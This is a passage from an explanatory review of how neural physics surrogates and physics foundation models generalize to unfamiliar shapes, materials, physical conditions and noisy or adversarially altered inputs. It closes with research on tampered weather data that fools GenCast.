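For their hardest test, Shaffer and colleagues trained on steady flow through a unit square with up to three round obstacles. The test domains were up to five times as long and held up to six obstacles. Some had square obstacles or a sloping step of up to 30 degrees. Geo-NeW's error was 42.2% of the size of the true solution, compared with 83% to 92% for three earlier networks that map the geometry directly to a solution. A model that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 100%, so the earlier networks were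 nearly useless on this test, and 42.2% is still far too much for design work. When the domain kept its original length, the errors were 7.87% for Geo-NeW and 13.1% for the best competitor. On new examples of the kind used in training, Geo-NeW had an error of 1.93%, and the others had 3.1% to 5.3%.

The researchers also tried to repair Transolver, one of the earlier networks, by rescaling the coordinates of an altered domain to fit the unit square of the training data. The error fell, but the prediction then showed obstacles that did not exist.

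It is less clear how much of Geo-NeW's advantage comes from the built-in laws, because it also receives a mesh, while the earlier networks receive only a cloud of points. In a comparison after a shorter training run, a plain network with points as input had an error of 8.8%. Changing the input to a mesh alone reduced the error to 7.2%, adding the built-in structure alone reduced it to 6.8%, and doing both reduced it to 5.2%. But this comparison used familiar kinds of shapes, so it doesn't settle what helps on unfamiliar ones.

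Geo-NeW is less accurate on unfamiliar shapes, even when its design suits the equation. For steady diffusion around a polygonal hole, its error was 0.033% when the hole had three or four sides, as in training. With more than five sides, its error was 2.14%, about 65 times as much, while the competitors' errors were between 4.6% and 8.9%.

Geo-NeW solves a system of equations for every prediction, so it takes more computing time than a network that predicts the solution directly. It also requires a mesh, and the cap on its flows restricts the physics it can represent. The experiments cover only two-dimensional steady problems. Its results on standard benchmarks are mixed. Its error for flow in pipes was 0.11%, compared with 0.38% for the best earlier model, but its error for air flowing around a wing section was 0.82%, twice that of the best earlier model.

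### Cutting an unfamiliar domain into familiar pieces

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Operator Learning with Domain Decomposition for Geometry Generalization in PDE Solving*, train a network to solve a PDE on random polygons with random boundary values. To handle a new domain, a program cuts it into overlapping pieces that resemble those polygons and starts from a guess at the solution. The network solves the equation on each piece, using the current guess as the boundary value wherever the piece borders the rest of the domain. The program blends the results into a new guess and repeats until the guess converges.

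If a piece is too large or its boundary values are too high, the program scales it into the training range, then scales the answer back. This is valid only if the equation has the corresponding symmetry.

On three new domains, a network that solved each domain as a whole had errors of 22% to 28% for Laplace's equation, which describes steady diffusion, with fixed boundary values. Solving each domain piece by piece reduced the errors to about 2%. For seepage through porous material, errors fell from 16%, 63% and 167% to 8%, 8% and 5.4%. The gain was smaller for heat conduction, where errors fell from 11.5–30% to 5.3–11%.

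Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that the network adds to the solution a conventional solver would reach by the same blending. Suppose the network's error on any piece is at most c, each point lies in at most t pieces, and the program applies a fraction τ of each correction. If a round of blending with an exact solver shrinks the remaining error by a factor ρ below 1, the added error is at most

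τtc/(1 − ρ).

This is the same kind of sum as the bound for rollouts, and it levels off because ρ is below 1. With τ = 0.1, t = 3 and ρ = 0.97, the limit is ten times c. The proof covers a class of equations that includes diffusion. Non-linear equations have no such guarantee, although the method did well on the non-linear equation in the main tests.

Splitting the domain into pieces works if the pieces resemble the training data, even when the whole domain does not. In the L-shaped channel, a program could in principle rotate the arm beyond the bend into the direction of the training data. But none of the five problems in the main tests is a flow of that type, and the proof doesn't cover such flows. Shaffer and colleagues did test flow past obstacles, so the errors of 2% in one study and 42% in the other don't show which method is better. Both methods lose some of the speed that makes surrogates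 attractive. The piecewise method, for example, runs the network on every piece in every round.

### New materials

New materials are harder to predict than new shapes because the positions of the points do not show stiffness or stickiness. If the researcher supplies the value of such a property, a model may be able to interpolate between the values it was trained on. Ren and colleagues trained GPWM on objects with stiffnesses of 10, 100 and 1,000 kilopascals (kPa) and tested it at 30 and 300 kPa. The error of the specialised version rose only from 47.3 to 48.9 mm.

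The tests with grains went slightly outside the training range. The solver behind them uses the Mohr–Coulomb rule, which gives the shear stress at which a granular material starts to slide:

strength = c + σ tan φ.

Here σ is the pressure that holds the layers together, the friction angle φ describes how strongly the grains resist sliding over each other, and the cohesion c describes how strongly they stick together. A material with φ = 30° and c = 0.1 kPa has a strength of 1.25 kPa at a pressure of 2 kPa, which occurs about 11 cm below the surface in these columns. A purely sticky material with c = 1.25 kPa has the same strength at that depth. At 4 kPa, the frictional material's strength rises to 2.4 kPa, while the sticky material's stays at 1.25 kPa. Data on one of these materials therefore give a model little basis for predicting the other.

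Manoharan and colleagues began with a simulator trained on 26 simulations of the frictional material. For sticky materials, it predicted nearly the same flow at every level of cohesion. They then added a small network that takes in the friction angle or the cohesion and rescales the simulator's internal numbers. They trained this network on 12 simulations for each additional material.

When trained on friction angles from 20° to 40°, the extended simulator kept its accuracy at 17.5° and 42.5°. When it was trained on cohesions from 0.5 to 1.25 kPa, its error was larger at 0.375 and 1.375 kPa but still almost ten times lower than the original simulator's. The abstract gives the extrapolation in cohesion as 0.25 kPa, but the tested values lie only 0.125 kPa outside the training range. Because the tests went beyond the training range by only an eighth of its width for friction and a sixth for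 cohesion, they provide good evidence for materials close to that range but none for distant materials.

A material's properties often haven't been measured, but one can try to infer them from how it moves. Manoharan and colleagues searched for the cohesion that best reproduced the final state of a simulated collapse and found 1.117 kPa, close to the true value of 1.125 kPa. Such a search has to rerun the simulator for every candidate value, and each run takes about 7 seconds.

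MaNGO replaces the search with a second network, which condenses a few example simulations of the same material into a short list of numbers. The simulator takes this list as an extra input. In tests by Dahlinger and colleagues, two or three examples were enough for strong results, and MaNGO's errors came close to those of a version that was given the true material properties. But the examples must include the position of every mesh point at every moment, which ordinary sensors cannot supply.

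A successor called PEACH needs only point clouds, which are sets of surface points from a depth camera. In *Point Cloud Sequence Encoding for Material-conditioned Graph Network Simulators*, Dahlinger, Gyenes and colleagues (2026) give it one to eight recordings of the material in motion and the starting shape of the object to simulate. PEACH then predicts the whole motion at once, without a rollout. It was more accurate than MaNGO in three of four simulated scenes, even though MaNGO had the complete meshes.

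The researchers trained PEACH without the extreme values of Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a block bulges sideways when squeezed, and then tested it on those values. PEACH's error stayed close to that of a model given the true ratio, which suggests that PEACH can still infer the material outside its training range. The comparison is less informative about the absolute error, because the model given the true ratio presumably had to extrapolate too.

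The researchers also tested PEACH on a real trampoline. A robot dropped steel and plastic balls onto latex sheets of three thicknesses while a stereo camera recorded the bounce. PEACH was trained only on simulated data, and one of the balls, at 60 mm across, was slightly larger than any in those data. PEACH still predicted the stretching of the sheet better than every competing model. One of these models received the measured properties of the ball and sheet, but the researchers had to estimate some of its inputs from the literature, so the result does not show that inferring the properties works better than knowing them exactly. After the bounce, errors grew for all models.

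### An object the input cannot describe

These experiments test only objects that the model's input can represent. GPWM receives new objects as complete sets of particles, Geo-NeW's obstacles are holes in the mesh, and PEACH's materials affect the recordings.

The closest evidence comes from models that lack information about the material. In the trampoline test, a version of the simulator without any recordings predicted a small dent for every ball and sheet, as expected of a model that can only average over a missing variable. But the missing properties did vary in its training data, so this case differs from that of an object that never appears there.

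Inferring properties from motion could make predictions worse. The earlier spring, with a rubber stop at 0.04 m, gives 15.4 N at 0.045 m. If a model can adjust only a single stiffness and is fitted to this one reading, the fit will treat the whole force as coming from the spring and give a stiffness of 342 N/m. At 0.03 m, where the spring does not touch the stop, the model will then predict 10.3 N instead of 3.27 N. Dahlinger and colleagues warn that PEACH may fail silently outside its validated conditions.

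A built-in conservation law can also force a model to make a wrong prediction. If a pipe has a leak that is missing from the model's input, a model that conserves mass exactly will predict that everything flowing in comes out at the far end. Geo-NeW has an optional learned source term for influences the model otherwise omits, but Shaffer and colleagues switched it off in all their evaluations.

It would not be hard to test this directly by putting a glass wall into the solver's scene and deleting the wall's points from the model's input. Running the same scene with the points included would separate the effect of the wall being unfamiliar from the effect of it being invisible to the model.

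### Who chooses the unfamiliar case

In the simulated tests, the researchers chose what was new and usually varied one or two things at a time, so they can tell that extra objects worsen PhysCtrl's results more than new shapes do. However, the tests cover only the cases the researchers thought to try, and don't show how often such cases arise in use. The tests also treat the solver's answer as correct. Ren and colleagues screened their simulations for obvious faults, but they note that this doesn't establish that the solver had converged to the right answer.

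When engineers use a model to find a good design or movement, an optimisation program chooses the inputs. In one of GPWM's planning tests, a program searched freely for gripper movements that would lift an object to a target, judging each by GPWM's prediction. Some movements succeeded in the prediction but failed in the simulator. In the pushing and lifting tasks, free searches closed on average at most 1% of the distance to the target, compared with 40% to 57% when Ren and colleagues confined the search to movements that GPWM itself generates. Much of this difference arises because random movements rarely touch the object in a useful way, so the figures do not measure prediction errors alone. Still, a program that searches for the best predicted outcome will tend to favour inputs for which the model's predictions are too optimistic, a tendency that a researcher picking new shapes by hand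 does not have.

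## Simulation tests with unseen physical conditions

A surrogate trained on collapsing sand is no use for predicting smoke, so engineers usually build a new model for each kind of physics. Developers of physics foundation models hope to avoid this by pretraining one model on many partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how quantities such as heat, velocity or concentration change over space and time. A user then fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of examples from their own problem. The papers that introduced Poseidon (2024), GPhyT (2025) and MORPH (2025) all have "foundation model" in their titles, although GPhyT's is the more cautious *Towards a Physics Foundation Model*.

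The hope has some basis, because different equations share terms. Diffusion smooths out temperature, chemical concentration and the swirls in a fluid in much the same way, so a network trained on it in one system might need less data to learn it in another. However, Serrano, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting* that such models are effectively limited to the range of behaviour in their pretraining data, and that fine-tuning requires examples of the new physics, which the user may not have.

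### How PhysBiasBench works

*Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test and introduces a benchmark for it called PhysBiasBench. The paper compares five architectures: Poseidon, GPhyT, MORPH, DPOT and MPP. Each has four variants, one trained from scratch and three (small, medium and large) pretrained and then fine-tuned on the benchmark's data.

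The eight test problems include a spreading population (the Fisher–KPP equation), two reacting chemicals (Gray–Scott), a stirred fluid (Kolmogorov flow), a fluid whose swirls die out (Decay), and waves. For each problem, a solver produced sequences of 100 frames on a 64 by 64 grid. A model receives five frames and predicts the next fifteen, the last five of which go beyond the rollout length used in training.

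Chu and colleagues varied two things, each in five steps. One is the complexity of the starting state, for example one to five blobs. The other, which they call dynamic scale, is the time between frames: the program keeps every frame of the simulation, or only every second, third, fourth or fifth. This gives a grid of 25 test conditions. The training data cover only three of them:

- every second frame, with simple starting states
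- every third frame, with medium ones
- every fourth frame, with complex ones.

Of the other 22 conditions, six are new combinations of familiar values, six have an unfamiliar frame interval, six have an unfamiliar complexity, and four are unfamiliar in both. The researchers also trained every model on three mixtures, with more weight on the simple condition, equal weight on all three, or more weight on the complex one.

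The benchmark's 60,000 measurements cover every combination of 5 architectures, 4 variants, 8 equations, 3 mixtures, 25 conditions and 5 prediction horizons. The measurements are not all independent, because the horizons overlap. All eight equations also appear in the training data, so the benchmark tests models on new conditions but not on new equations.

### Errors under familiar and unfamiliar conditions

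The basic error E is again relative to the size of the true field. It varied widely even under familiar conditions. The median error of the 20 model variants was 1.1% on Fisher–KPP, while the medium-sized MORPH had an error of 133% on the wave equation, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere.

To measure the effect of a shift, Chu and colleagues define a ratio called ShiftDamage. For a given model and equation,

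ShiftDamage = E in the new condition / average E in the three familiar conditions.

A ratio of 1 means the new condition is no harder than the familiar ones. With the balanced mixture, the median was 1.3 for an unfamiliar complexity, 1.9 for an unfamiliar frame interval and 1.6 for both together. The mean was much higher, about 4.8, both for an unfamiliar interval and for the two shifts combined. In the hardest conditions, the error was roughly 7 to 8 times the familiar error, and for the wave equation alone the ratio was around 9 at both unfamiliar intervals. The error fell in some conditions with simple starting states.

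Such a ratio can be large just because the error under familiar conditions is small. Suppose a model's error rises from 0.01 to 0.09 on one equation and from 0.5 to 0.6 on another. The ratios are 9 and 1.2, with a mean of 5.1, but the average error rises only from 0.255 to 0.345. We therefore also need the absolute errors, which Chu and colleagues report.

| Test conditions | Error, simple mixture | Error, complex mixture | Ratio, simple mixture | Ratio, complex mixture |
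|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.240 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New combination | 0.298 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
| New complexity | 0.304 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| New frame interval | 0.436 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |
| Both new | 0.429 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.96 |

Absolute error rose under every kind of shift. With the balanced mixture, average error roughly doubled, from 0.225 under familiar conditions to 0.428 at a new frame interval. This is a much smaller increase than the mean ratio of 4.8 suggests.

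Moving from the simple to the complex mixture raises every ratio, even though the errors themselves fall slightly in every row, because the familiar error falls by a larger proportion. Chu and colleagues conclude that more complex training data alone does not make models robust. Their data support this only for a change of proportions, because all three mixtures contain the same three conditions. No mixture added a new frame interval, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much broader data would help.

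Ratios also need care when comparing architectures. DPOT had the largest average ratio outside the familiar conditions, 8.66, but it also had the lowest first-frame error inside them, so the ratio doesn't show that DPOT is the least accurate under shift. The same applies to error growth along a rollout. Averaged over ten frames, Poseidon's error was only 2.1 times its first-frame error, compared with 4.3 times for DPOT, but Poseidon started from a much larger error. On the wave equation under familiar conditions, the large DPOT's error was 10% by the fifteenth frame, and the large Poseidon's was 61%.

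### What skipping frames changes

"Dynamic scale" sounds like a change in the physics, but the solver runs only once for each starting state, and the program then drops frames. For an equation of the form ∂u/∂t = N(u), keeping every fifth frame produces the same sequence as keeping every frame of the system

∂u/∂t = 5N(u).

In effect, everything happens five times as fast. In a fluid, the swirling and the friction speed up by the same factor, so the balance between them, which largely decides whether a flow is smooth or turbulent, stays the same. A thicker fluid would change that balance, and the frame interval cannot stand in for it. (For Kolmogorov flow, the complexity axis does alter the equation, because it changes the pattern of the stirring force.)

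A longer interval also takes the model to later stages of the simulation. Each test sequence has 20 frames, so at the longest interval it ends at frame 95 of the original run, while the longest training sequences end at frame 76. These later states may cause part of the error at long intervals.

This explanation cannot account for the errors at the shortest interval, where the sequence ends at frame 19 and the field changes less between frames than in training. In the wave simulations, a ripple travels 0.64 grid cells per frame at this interval, compared with 1.3 to 2.6 in the training data. The five input frames show this slower movement, yet the error was still around nine times that under familiar conditions. Perhaps the models had learned to move waves by the usual distance instead of inferring the distance from the input, but Chu and colleagues did not examine what the models had learned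 internally. The practical risk for users is that data recorded at a different rate may be out of distribution even if the physical system is the same.

### Whether pretraining and size help

To isolate the effect of pretraining, Chu and colleagues compared the medium-sized pretrained variant of each architecture with a network of the same size trained from scratch. Pretraining increased the average error over all 25 conditions in 15 of the 40 pairs of architecture and equation. On average, it increased the error by 2.3%.

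That average depends heavily on one pair. Pretraining raised Poseidon's error on Fisher–KPP by 199%, and without this case the average would be a gain of about 3%. Under familiar conditions, however, the pretrained Poseidon had a slightly lower first-frame error on this equation than the one trained from scratch (1.2% versus 1.5%), and it was still ahead at the fifteenth frame. The harm must therefore come from the unfamiliar conditions, and a held-out test from the training distribution would not have revealed it.

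Pretraining sometimes helped a lot. On the fluid with decaying swirls, again under familiar conditions, it reduced DPOT's error at the fifteenth frame from 81% to 18%. But the benchmark shows that a large gain under familiar conditions doesn't guarantee one under other conditions.

Increasing model size also had mixed results. The large variant was the best of the three pretrained sizes in 23 of the 40 pairs, but a medium or large variant did worse than the small one in 20 of 80 comparisons (25%). MORPH accounts for nine of these 20 cases and GPhyT for only one. In six of the 20, the larger variant was worse by 3% or less, a difference that might disappear if the models were retrained with different random starting weights. Other differences are far too large to dismiss. On Fisher–KPP, for example, Poseidon's medium and large variants had errors more than two and a half times the small one's.

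### A ranking that reverses outside the range

*Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (Frieden, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the best model in a held-out test was not the best elsewhere, so an engineer can't always rely on such a test to choose a model. Continuum robots are flexible rods that bend when motors pull on tendons running along the rod, and surgeons can use them to reach awkward places. The researchers trained four small neural operators, none of them a foundation model, on 80,000 simulated designs. Each predicts the robot's shape from properties such as its length, thickness and tendon tensions.

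Two of the operators were DeepONets, which combine one network for the design with another for the position along the rod. The plain DeepONet predicts the positions of the four tendons directly. DeepONetPose predicts the rod's centre line and its orientation at each point, from which the program works out where the tendons are. Inside the training range, DeepONetPose was the most accurate of the four operators. By 20% beyond that range, it had become the least accurate and the plain DeepONet the most accurate. Frieden and colleagues suspect that DeepONetPose's error grew because of the step that turns the network's raw output into a valid rotation, which can amplify small errors.

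Just outside the range, accuracy improved, in some cases from about 90% to 97%. This is because the researchers raised every design property above its range, and some of these changes make the robot stiffer. A stiffer robot bends less, so its shape is easier to predict. The bending stiffness of a round rod is proportional to Er⁴, where E is Young's modulus (the stiffness of the material) and r is the radius, so a rod at the top of both ranges is about seven and a half times as stiff as one in the middle.

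This also means the test covered only one side of the range. A rod whose modulus and radius are both 20% below the lower limits would be a third as stiff as the softest rod in the training data. It would probably bend more and be harder to predict, although it is no further outside the range in percentage terms.

### Recombining learned operators

Serrano and colleagues propose a way to handle new physics without changing the trained weights. They start from DISCO, a 2025 model in which a large network takes a few frames as input and generates a small network, called an operator, that computes the system's rate of change. Running DISCO on the training simulations produces a dictionary of these operators, f₁, f₂, and so on.

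For example, the training data might contain pure drift, in which a pattern moves at speeds up to 1, and pure diffusion, with strengths up to 1. A new system then drifts and diffuses at once. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It takes 16 observed frames of the new system and measures how well each operator in the dictionary predicts every frame from the one before.
2. It keeps the best few, typically four, and tries adding every other operator to each of them.
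3. It keeps the best few combinations and repeats, until the improvement falls below 5% or the combination has five operators.
4. It uses the best combination to predict the future.

To apply f₁ + f₂ over a time step, the program runs f₁ for half the step, f₂ for the full step, then f₁ for the other half. This is called operator splitting, and numerical analysts have used it with ordinary solvers since the 1960s. For exact operators, the error per step shrinks with the cube of the step's length.

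Because rates of change add up, the method can also reach beyond the training range. A drift at speed 2.5 is roughly the sum of three operators with speeds of 1, 0.9 and 0.6. When Serrano and colleagues tested speeds between 1 and 3, the search reduced DISCO's error from 77% to 5%. For diffusion strengths between 1 and 3, it reduced the error from 16% to 0.2%. (They describe the largest improvement over DISCO as more than 200-fold, but these two errors differ by a factor of about 80.)

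They also trained on frictionless flow and pure diffusion separately, then tested on real viscous flow, which combines the two. The error fell from 57% to 6.6%, while the best competing model had an error of 20%. The method was the most accurate on six of seven such combinations. The competitors included MPP, but the researchers trained every model from scratch on the same small data sets, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a fully pretrained foundation model would perform.

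These results depend on both the search and a change to DISCO's training that makes each operator work on starting states other than its own. For viscous flow, this change required knowing which training simulations shared the same physics. Without the change, the error was still 56% after the search.

The search cannot supply physics missing from the dictionary. To test this, Serrano and colleagues added a new term to a system with drift and diffusion. The term makes high parts of a pattern travel faster than low ones, which no operator in the dictionary does.

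| Strength of the new term | Error without search | Error with search | Estimated diffusion (true value 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.319 | 0.055 | 0.316 |
| 0.10 | 0.417 | 0.089 | 0.279 |
| 0.25 | 0.704 | 0.184 | 0.276 |
| 0.50 | 0.843 | 0.414 | 0.125 |
| 1.00 | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.048 |

The method tolerates a weak unknown term, but when the term is at full strength, the search yields almost no improvement. The diffusion estimate also becomes inaccurate, because the search adjusts it to compensate for the missing term. The same thing happened when a model with a single adjustable stiffness was fitted to the force of both a spring and a rubber stop.

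Each prediction takes 21 to 26 seconds on a powerful graphics processor, and the search takes most of that time. This is acceptable for a single forecast, but too slow for a design study with thousands of cases. Predictions would take longer in three dimensions. The operators must share the same grid and physical quantities, so a program could not combine an operator for temperature with one for velocity.

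### Adding a layer for each new condition

If an engineer can run a few new simulations, the obvious step is to fine-tune the model on them. But the model may then get worse at its old task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Methods for preventing this are called continual learning methods. *SLE-FNO* (Elhadidy, D'Souza and Arzani, 2026) compares nine of them, including its own, on simulated blood flow through an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The model receives five images of a substance spreading through the bulge and predicts the average friction of the blood on the wall, which is hard to measure in a patient.

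The original task A had 160 training simulations. Tasks B, C and D had only eight each, with vessel shapes and flow rates outside the range of A and of one another. Elhadidy and colleagues report a score, exp(−0.6 × relative error), instead of the error itself. A model that predicts zero everywhere still scores 0.55 on this scale, so poor predictions look better than they are. The errors below are converted from the average scores, so they are approximate.

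After training on A, the model had an error of about 2.5% on new cases of that task. Fine-tuning all its weights on B, C and D in turn raised its error on A to about 93%, which is hardly better than predicting zero. The model learned each new task when it was trained on it, with errors of about 16% on B, 38% on C and 24% on D, but by the end it no longer did well on B or C either.

SLE-FNO, the researchers' own method, freezes the original network and trains one additional layer per task. The layer runs in parallel with the frozen layers, and the program adds the two results before the final output:

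prediction = P(z_frozen + g_k),

where g_k is the output of the layer for task k and P is the frozen last stage of the network. For task A the program uses the original network alone. The error there stays at 2.5% by construction, because nothing in that calculation has changed. The errors on B, C and D were about 18%, 39% and 31%, slightly worse than plain fine-tuning achieved on each task when it was new.

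Freezing the original weights matters more than the specific design of SLE-FNO. LoRA and PiggyBack, two established methods that also freeze these weights, had final average scores of 0.875 and 0.872, compared with 0.876 for SLE-FNO. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. Replay, which mixes some of the old simulations into the new training data, scored up to 0.824, but it requires keeping the old simulations, which hospitals may not be allowed to do.

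SLE-FNO needs little extra memory. Each new layer increased the number of parameters by 1.5% for tasks B and C and by 4.4% for task D. The larger drawback is that each new condition requires eight new simulations before the model can handle it, and the 39% error on task C suggests that eight were not enough there. The errors on the new tasks are also uncertain because each of the five data splits had only two test simulations per task.

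Protection against forgetting also depends on choosing the right layer. In the main results, the researchers specified which task each case belonged to. In a separate test, the program compared each input with the training inputs of every task and chose the closest match. Accuracy dropped on task D and stayed the same on the others. An input that matches none of the tasks needs a new layer, and the system has no suitable model for it until someone runs the simulations needed to train that layer.

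## Experiments with noisy and faulty sensor readings

In simulation tests, a solver usually supplies the model's inputs, so they are exact. Models that help run a machine or forecast the weather depend on sensors, which can be wrong in several ways. To study the effects, researchers add an error of known size to inputs they trust and measure how much the predictions change.

### Why averaging removes some errors but not others

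Suppose the engineer holds the spring at 0.03 m, and the position sensor has random noise with a typical size of 0.002 m. The fitted line has a slope of 115 newtons per metre, so one noisy reading typically shifts the predicted force by 0.23 N. The noise is positive as often as negative, so averaging several readings partly cancels their errors. Averaging n independent readings reduces the typical error from σ to σ/√n. With 100 readings, the typical error in the force falls to 0.023 N.

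Averaging does not remove a constant offset. If the sensor reads 0.005 m too high, the average of a million readings is also 0.005 m too high. Slow drift is an offset that grows over time. A sensor that drifts by 0.0001 m a day reads 0.005 m too high after 50 days, and the average of the last ten days is still 0.0045 m too high. Comparing the sensor's readings with a known position would reveal either fault.

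Missing readings distort an average when the gaps depend on the quantity being measured. Suppose the spring moves evenly between 0 and 0.05 m and the sensor cuts out above 0.04 m. The remaining readings then average 0.02 m instead of 0.025 m, however many there are. If a program fills the gaps with zeros, those inputs to the model look like ordinary readings from an unloaded spring.

A worst-case error is the most harmful error of a given size, and researchers have to search for it. Averaging cannot cancel it because it always shifts the output in the harmful direction. It also does more damage relative to random noise as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a model adds up n inputs, each wrong by the same amount ε. If the signs of the errors are random, the total error is typically about ε√n, but if the errors all have the same sign, it is εn. The worst case is √n times as large, which is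 a factor of 10 for 100 inputs and more than 2,000 for 5 million inputs, about the number of values in a global weather state.

### Random noise and missing values

More training data may not help a model cope with noise. A reduced-order model speeds up a simulation by describing each state as a mixture of a few fixed patterns. Near a shock wave, this mixture shows ripples that the true solution doesn't have. In *Physics-Informed Learning of Probabilistic Gegenbauer Reconstruction for Transport-Dominated Problems*, Yan and Jiang (2026) trained a network to choose the settings of a method that removes such ripples. They fine-tuned it on 5 to 247 examples of one equation, then tested it on two kinds of unfamiliar input.

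When the inputs came from unfamiliar times in the simulation, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of fine-tuning examples. At that rate, going from 5 to 247 examples reduces the error by a factor of seven. In the other test, Yan and Jiang added random noise with a typical size of 1% to 10% of the signal's range, and the error stopped falling beyond a moderate number of examples. The fine-tuning examples were simulations without added noise, so the network could not learn much about noise from more of them. Even with the best settings, some noise would probably remain in the corrected signal. Yan and Jiang suggest removing noise from the input first or training the network for robustness.

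*StateXDiff* (2026) reports a similar limit for a model that predicts how single cells respond to a treatment. Measurements of gene activity in single cells are noisy and have many missing values. The model had lower errors than competing models at low and moderate levels of both problems, but at the highest levels a much simpler network did as well or better.

### Protein structures and microscope images

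Biologists measure the positions of a protein's atoms with some uncertainty, and flexible parts are often missing. In *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations* (ICML 2026), Duan and Zhang tested 11 pretrained biological models in 2,128 experiments with such faults, using seven datasets.

One of the models, GearNet, predicts what an enzyme does from a graph that links nearby parts of the protein. Its accuracy fell by 6% to 15% when the researchers added noise to the atoms' positions, deleted some of the protein's building blocks (residues) or removed side-chain atoms. The accuracy of BLAST, an older program that searches for known proteins with a similar sequence, hardly changed. However, BLAST doesn't use atom positions, so noise in them cannot affect it. Deleting residues is a fairer comparison because it also shortens the sequence that BLAST uses.

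Which fault harms a model most depends on the input it relies on. Strong position noise made both ESM3 and ProNet collapse, but wrong residue names made only ESM3 collapse, because it relies on the sequence while ProNet relies on the structure. Graphs that link all residues within a fixed distance have another weakness, because a tiny movement across that limit creates or deletes a link. In a worst-case test, a 1% difference between two graphs lowered GearNet's score from 0.7 to 0.1, where 1 is perfect.

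Duan and Zhang also tested CryoDRGN, which reconstructs a molecule's three-dimensional shape from many electron microscope images of frozen copies. The table shows the finest detail it could resolve, in ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), so lower numbers are better.

| Change to the images | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 3.50 | 7.20 | 64.66 |
| Blurred | 3.50 | 3.50 | 8.61 |
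| Rotated | 3.50 | 3.73 | 4.57 |
| Worst-case changes | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

Duan and Zhang attribute this stability partly to averaging, since noise cancels out when the program combines many images. Heavy noise still erased recognisable structure. Shifting the images was much more harmful, and averaging can't correct it because combining misplaced images blurs the result. At severity 5, the finest visible detail was larger than many whole proteins.

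Adding noise to each atom's position independently stretches and bends chemical bonds in ways that don't occur in real proteins. *Local-Frame Rotary Attention for Antibody-Specific Epitope Prediction* (2026) avoids this by moving the three backbone atoms of each residue together. Most of the geometry-based models in its tests still got worse as the noise increased, though by very different amounts.

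*Scaling-Aware Adapter for Structure-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests a language model that describes proteins in words. With noise of 2 Å in each coordinate, the overlap between its descriptions and the reference texts fell by 18%, from 0.513 to 0.423, which the paper presents as graceful degradation. But neighbouring carbon atoms are only about 1.5 Å apart, so noise of this size scrambles the local structure. Such a small drop may mean that the model makes little use of that structure.

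### Worst-case errors in five fields

*Scientific AI Systems Require Domain-Aware Robustness Validation*, published in *Cell Reports Physical Science* in July 2026, compares random noise with worst-case errors of the same size. Its preprint, *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), illustrates the difference with an image classifier. The classifier was right 89% of the time both on the original images and after random changes to the pixels, but only 18% of the time after worst-case changes of the same size. The table gives the preprint's results for five scientific models.

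| Model and task | What changed | Size of change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet, global weather | 20 weather variables, at every step of the rollout | About 5% | Worst case: false wind patterns and larger errors. Random noise: no such patterns |
| DeePMD-kit, energy and forces in methane | Positions of the atoms | About 1% | Severe errors with both, larger in the worst case |
| NNfoil-C, air pressure on a wing section | Positions of points on the surface | 3% | Worst case: errors almost always above 10%, up to 20%. Random noise: generally below 10% |
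| Model of quark–gluon plasma (matter at extreme temperature) | Temperature | 0.005 or 0.01 GeV, for temperatures of about 0.2 to 0.34 GeV | Larger errors in the worst case at most temperatures |
| BMQN, choice of antenna beam for a phone | Signal measurements | About 5% | Worst case: data rate fell from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second |

The phone's data rate fell by over 27%, which eliminated BMQN's advantage over the conventional method. At 0.24 GeV, random noise did more harm in the plasma model than the supposed worst case. The search for the worst case uses only how the error changes very close to the original input, so it can miss a larger error slightly further away.

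Changing an input can also change the right answer, so the error measured afterward may not all come from the model. For methane, Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional solver on the altered positions, so the remaining error comes from the network. For the weather, they compared the forecasts with what really happened. An atmosphere that differed by 5% would develop differently, so even a perfect model's forecast would change. The comparison therefore measures how much harm a bad reading can do, but not how much of that harm comes from the model. The methane result is limited in a different way, because the network had only 160 training examples.

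### Small changes that create or hide a storm

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested whether someone could falsify forecasts from GenCast, Google's AI weather model, by tampering with weather data. They let the noise in its input rise by at most 0.25% of the data's usual background error, which they estimate is less than a single satellite contributes. In the abstract, they describe changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but in the experiments they made tiny changes across the whole globe.

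The researchers chose 100 populated places and altered the input data from two days before a target time in 2022. On average, a noise increase of about 0.08% was enough for GenCast to forecast extreme wind or temperature, and less than 0.05% for extreme rain. At the full 0.25%, the forecast temperature rose by 24.6 °C, the rainfall by 221 mm in 12 hours, and the wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, which is comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane.

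Similar changes could hide real events. In the forecast for Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, the rain disappeared from the target region. Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall moved away from New Orleans. In the forecast for the 2006 European heat wave, temperatures around the North Sea fell to 5–10 °C, a larger drop than the researchers had intended and large enough to look suspicious. The input data, however, would have looked normal. Even with perfect knowledge of the usual noise level, a statistical test would have detected only about 3% of the changes that produced false wind and temperature extremes, and 0.2% of the changes that produced false rain extremes.

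An attacker would need the model's weights, which many developers of weather models publish, and would have to keep up the deception as new forecasts come out. Imgrund and colleagues altered the gridded data that GenCast receives, but a real attacker would have to alter the raw observations, which weather centres combine with many others before the model receives them. The experiments cover only GenCast, so they don't show how much the same data would change a conventional model's forecast.

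### What worst-case tests show about ordinary noise

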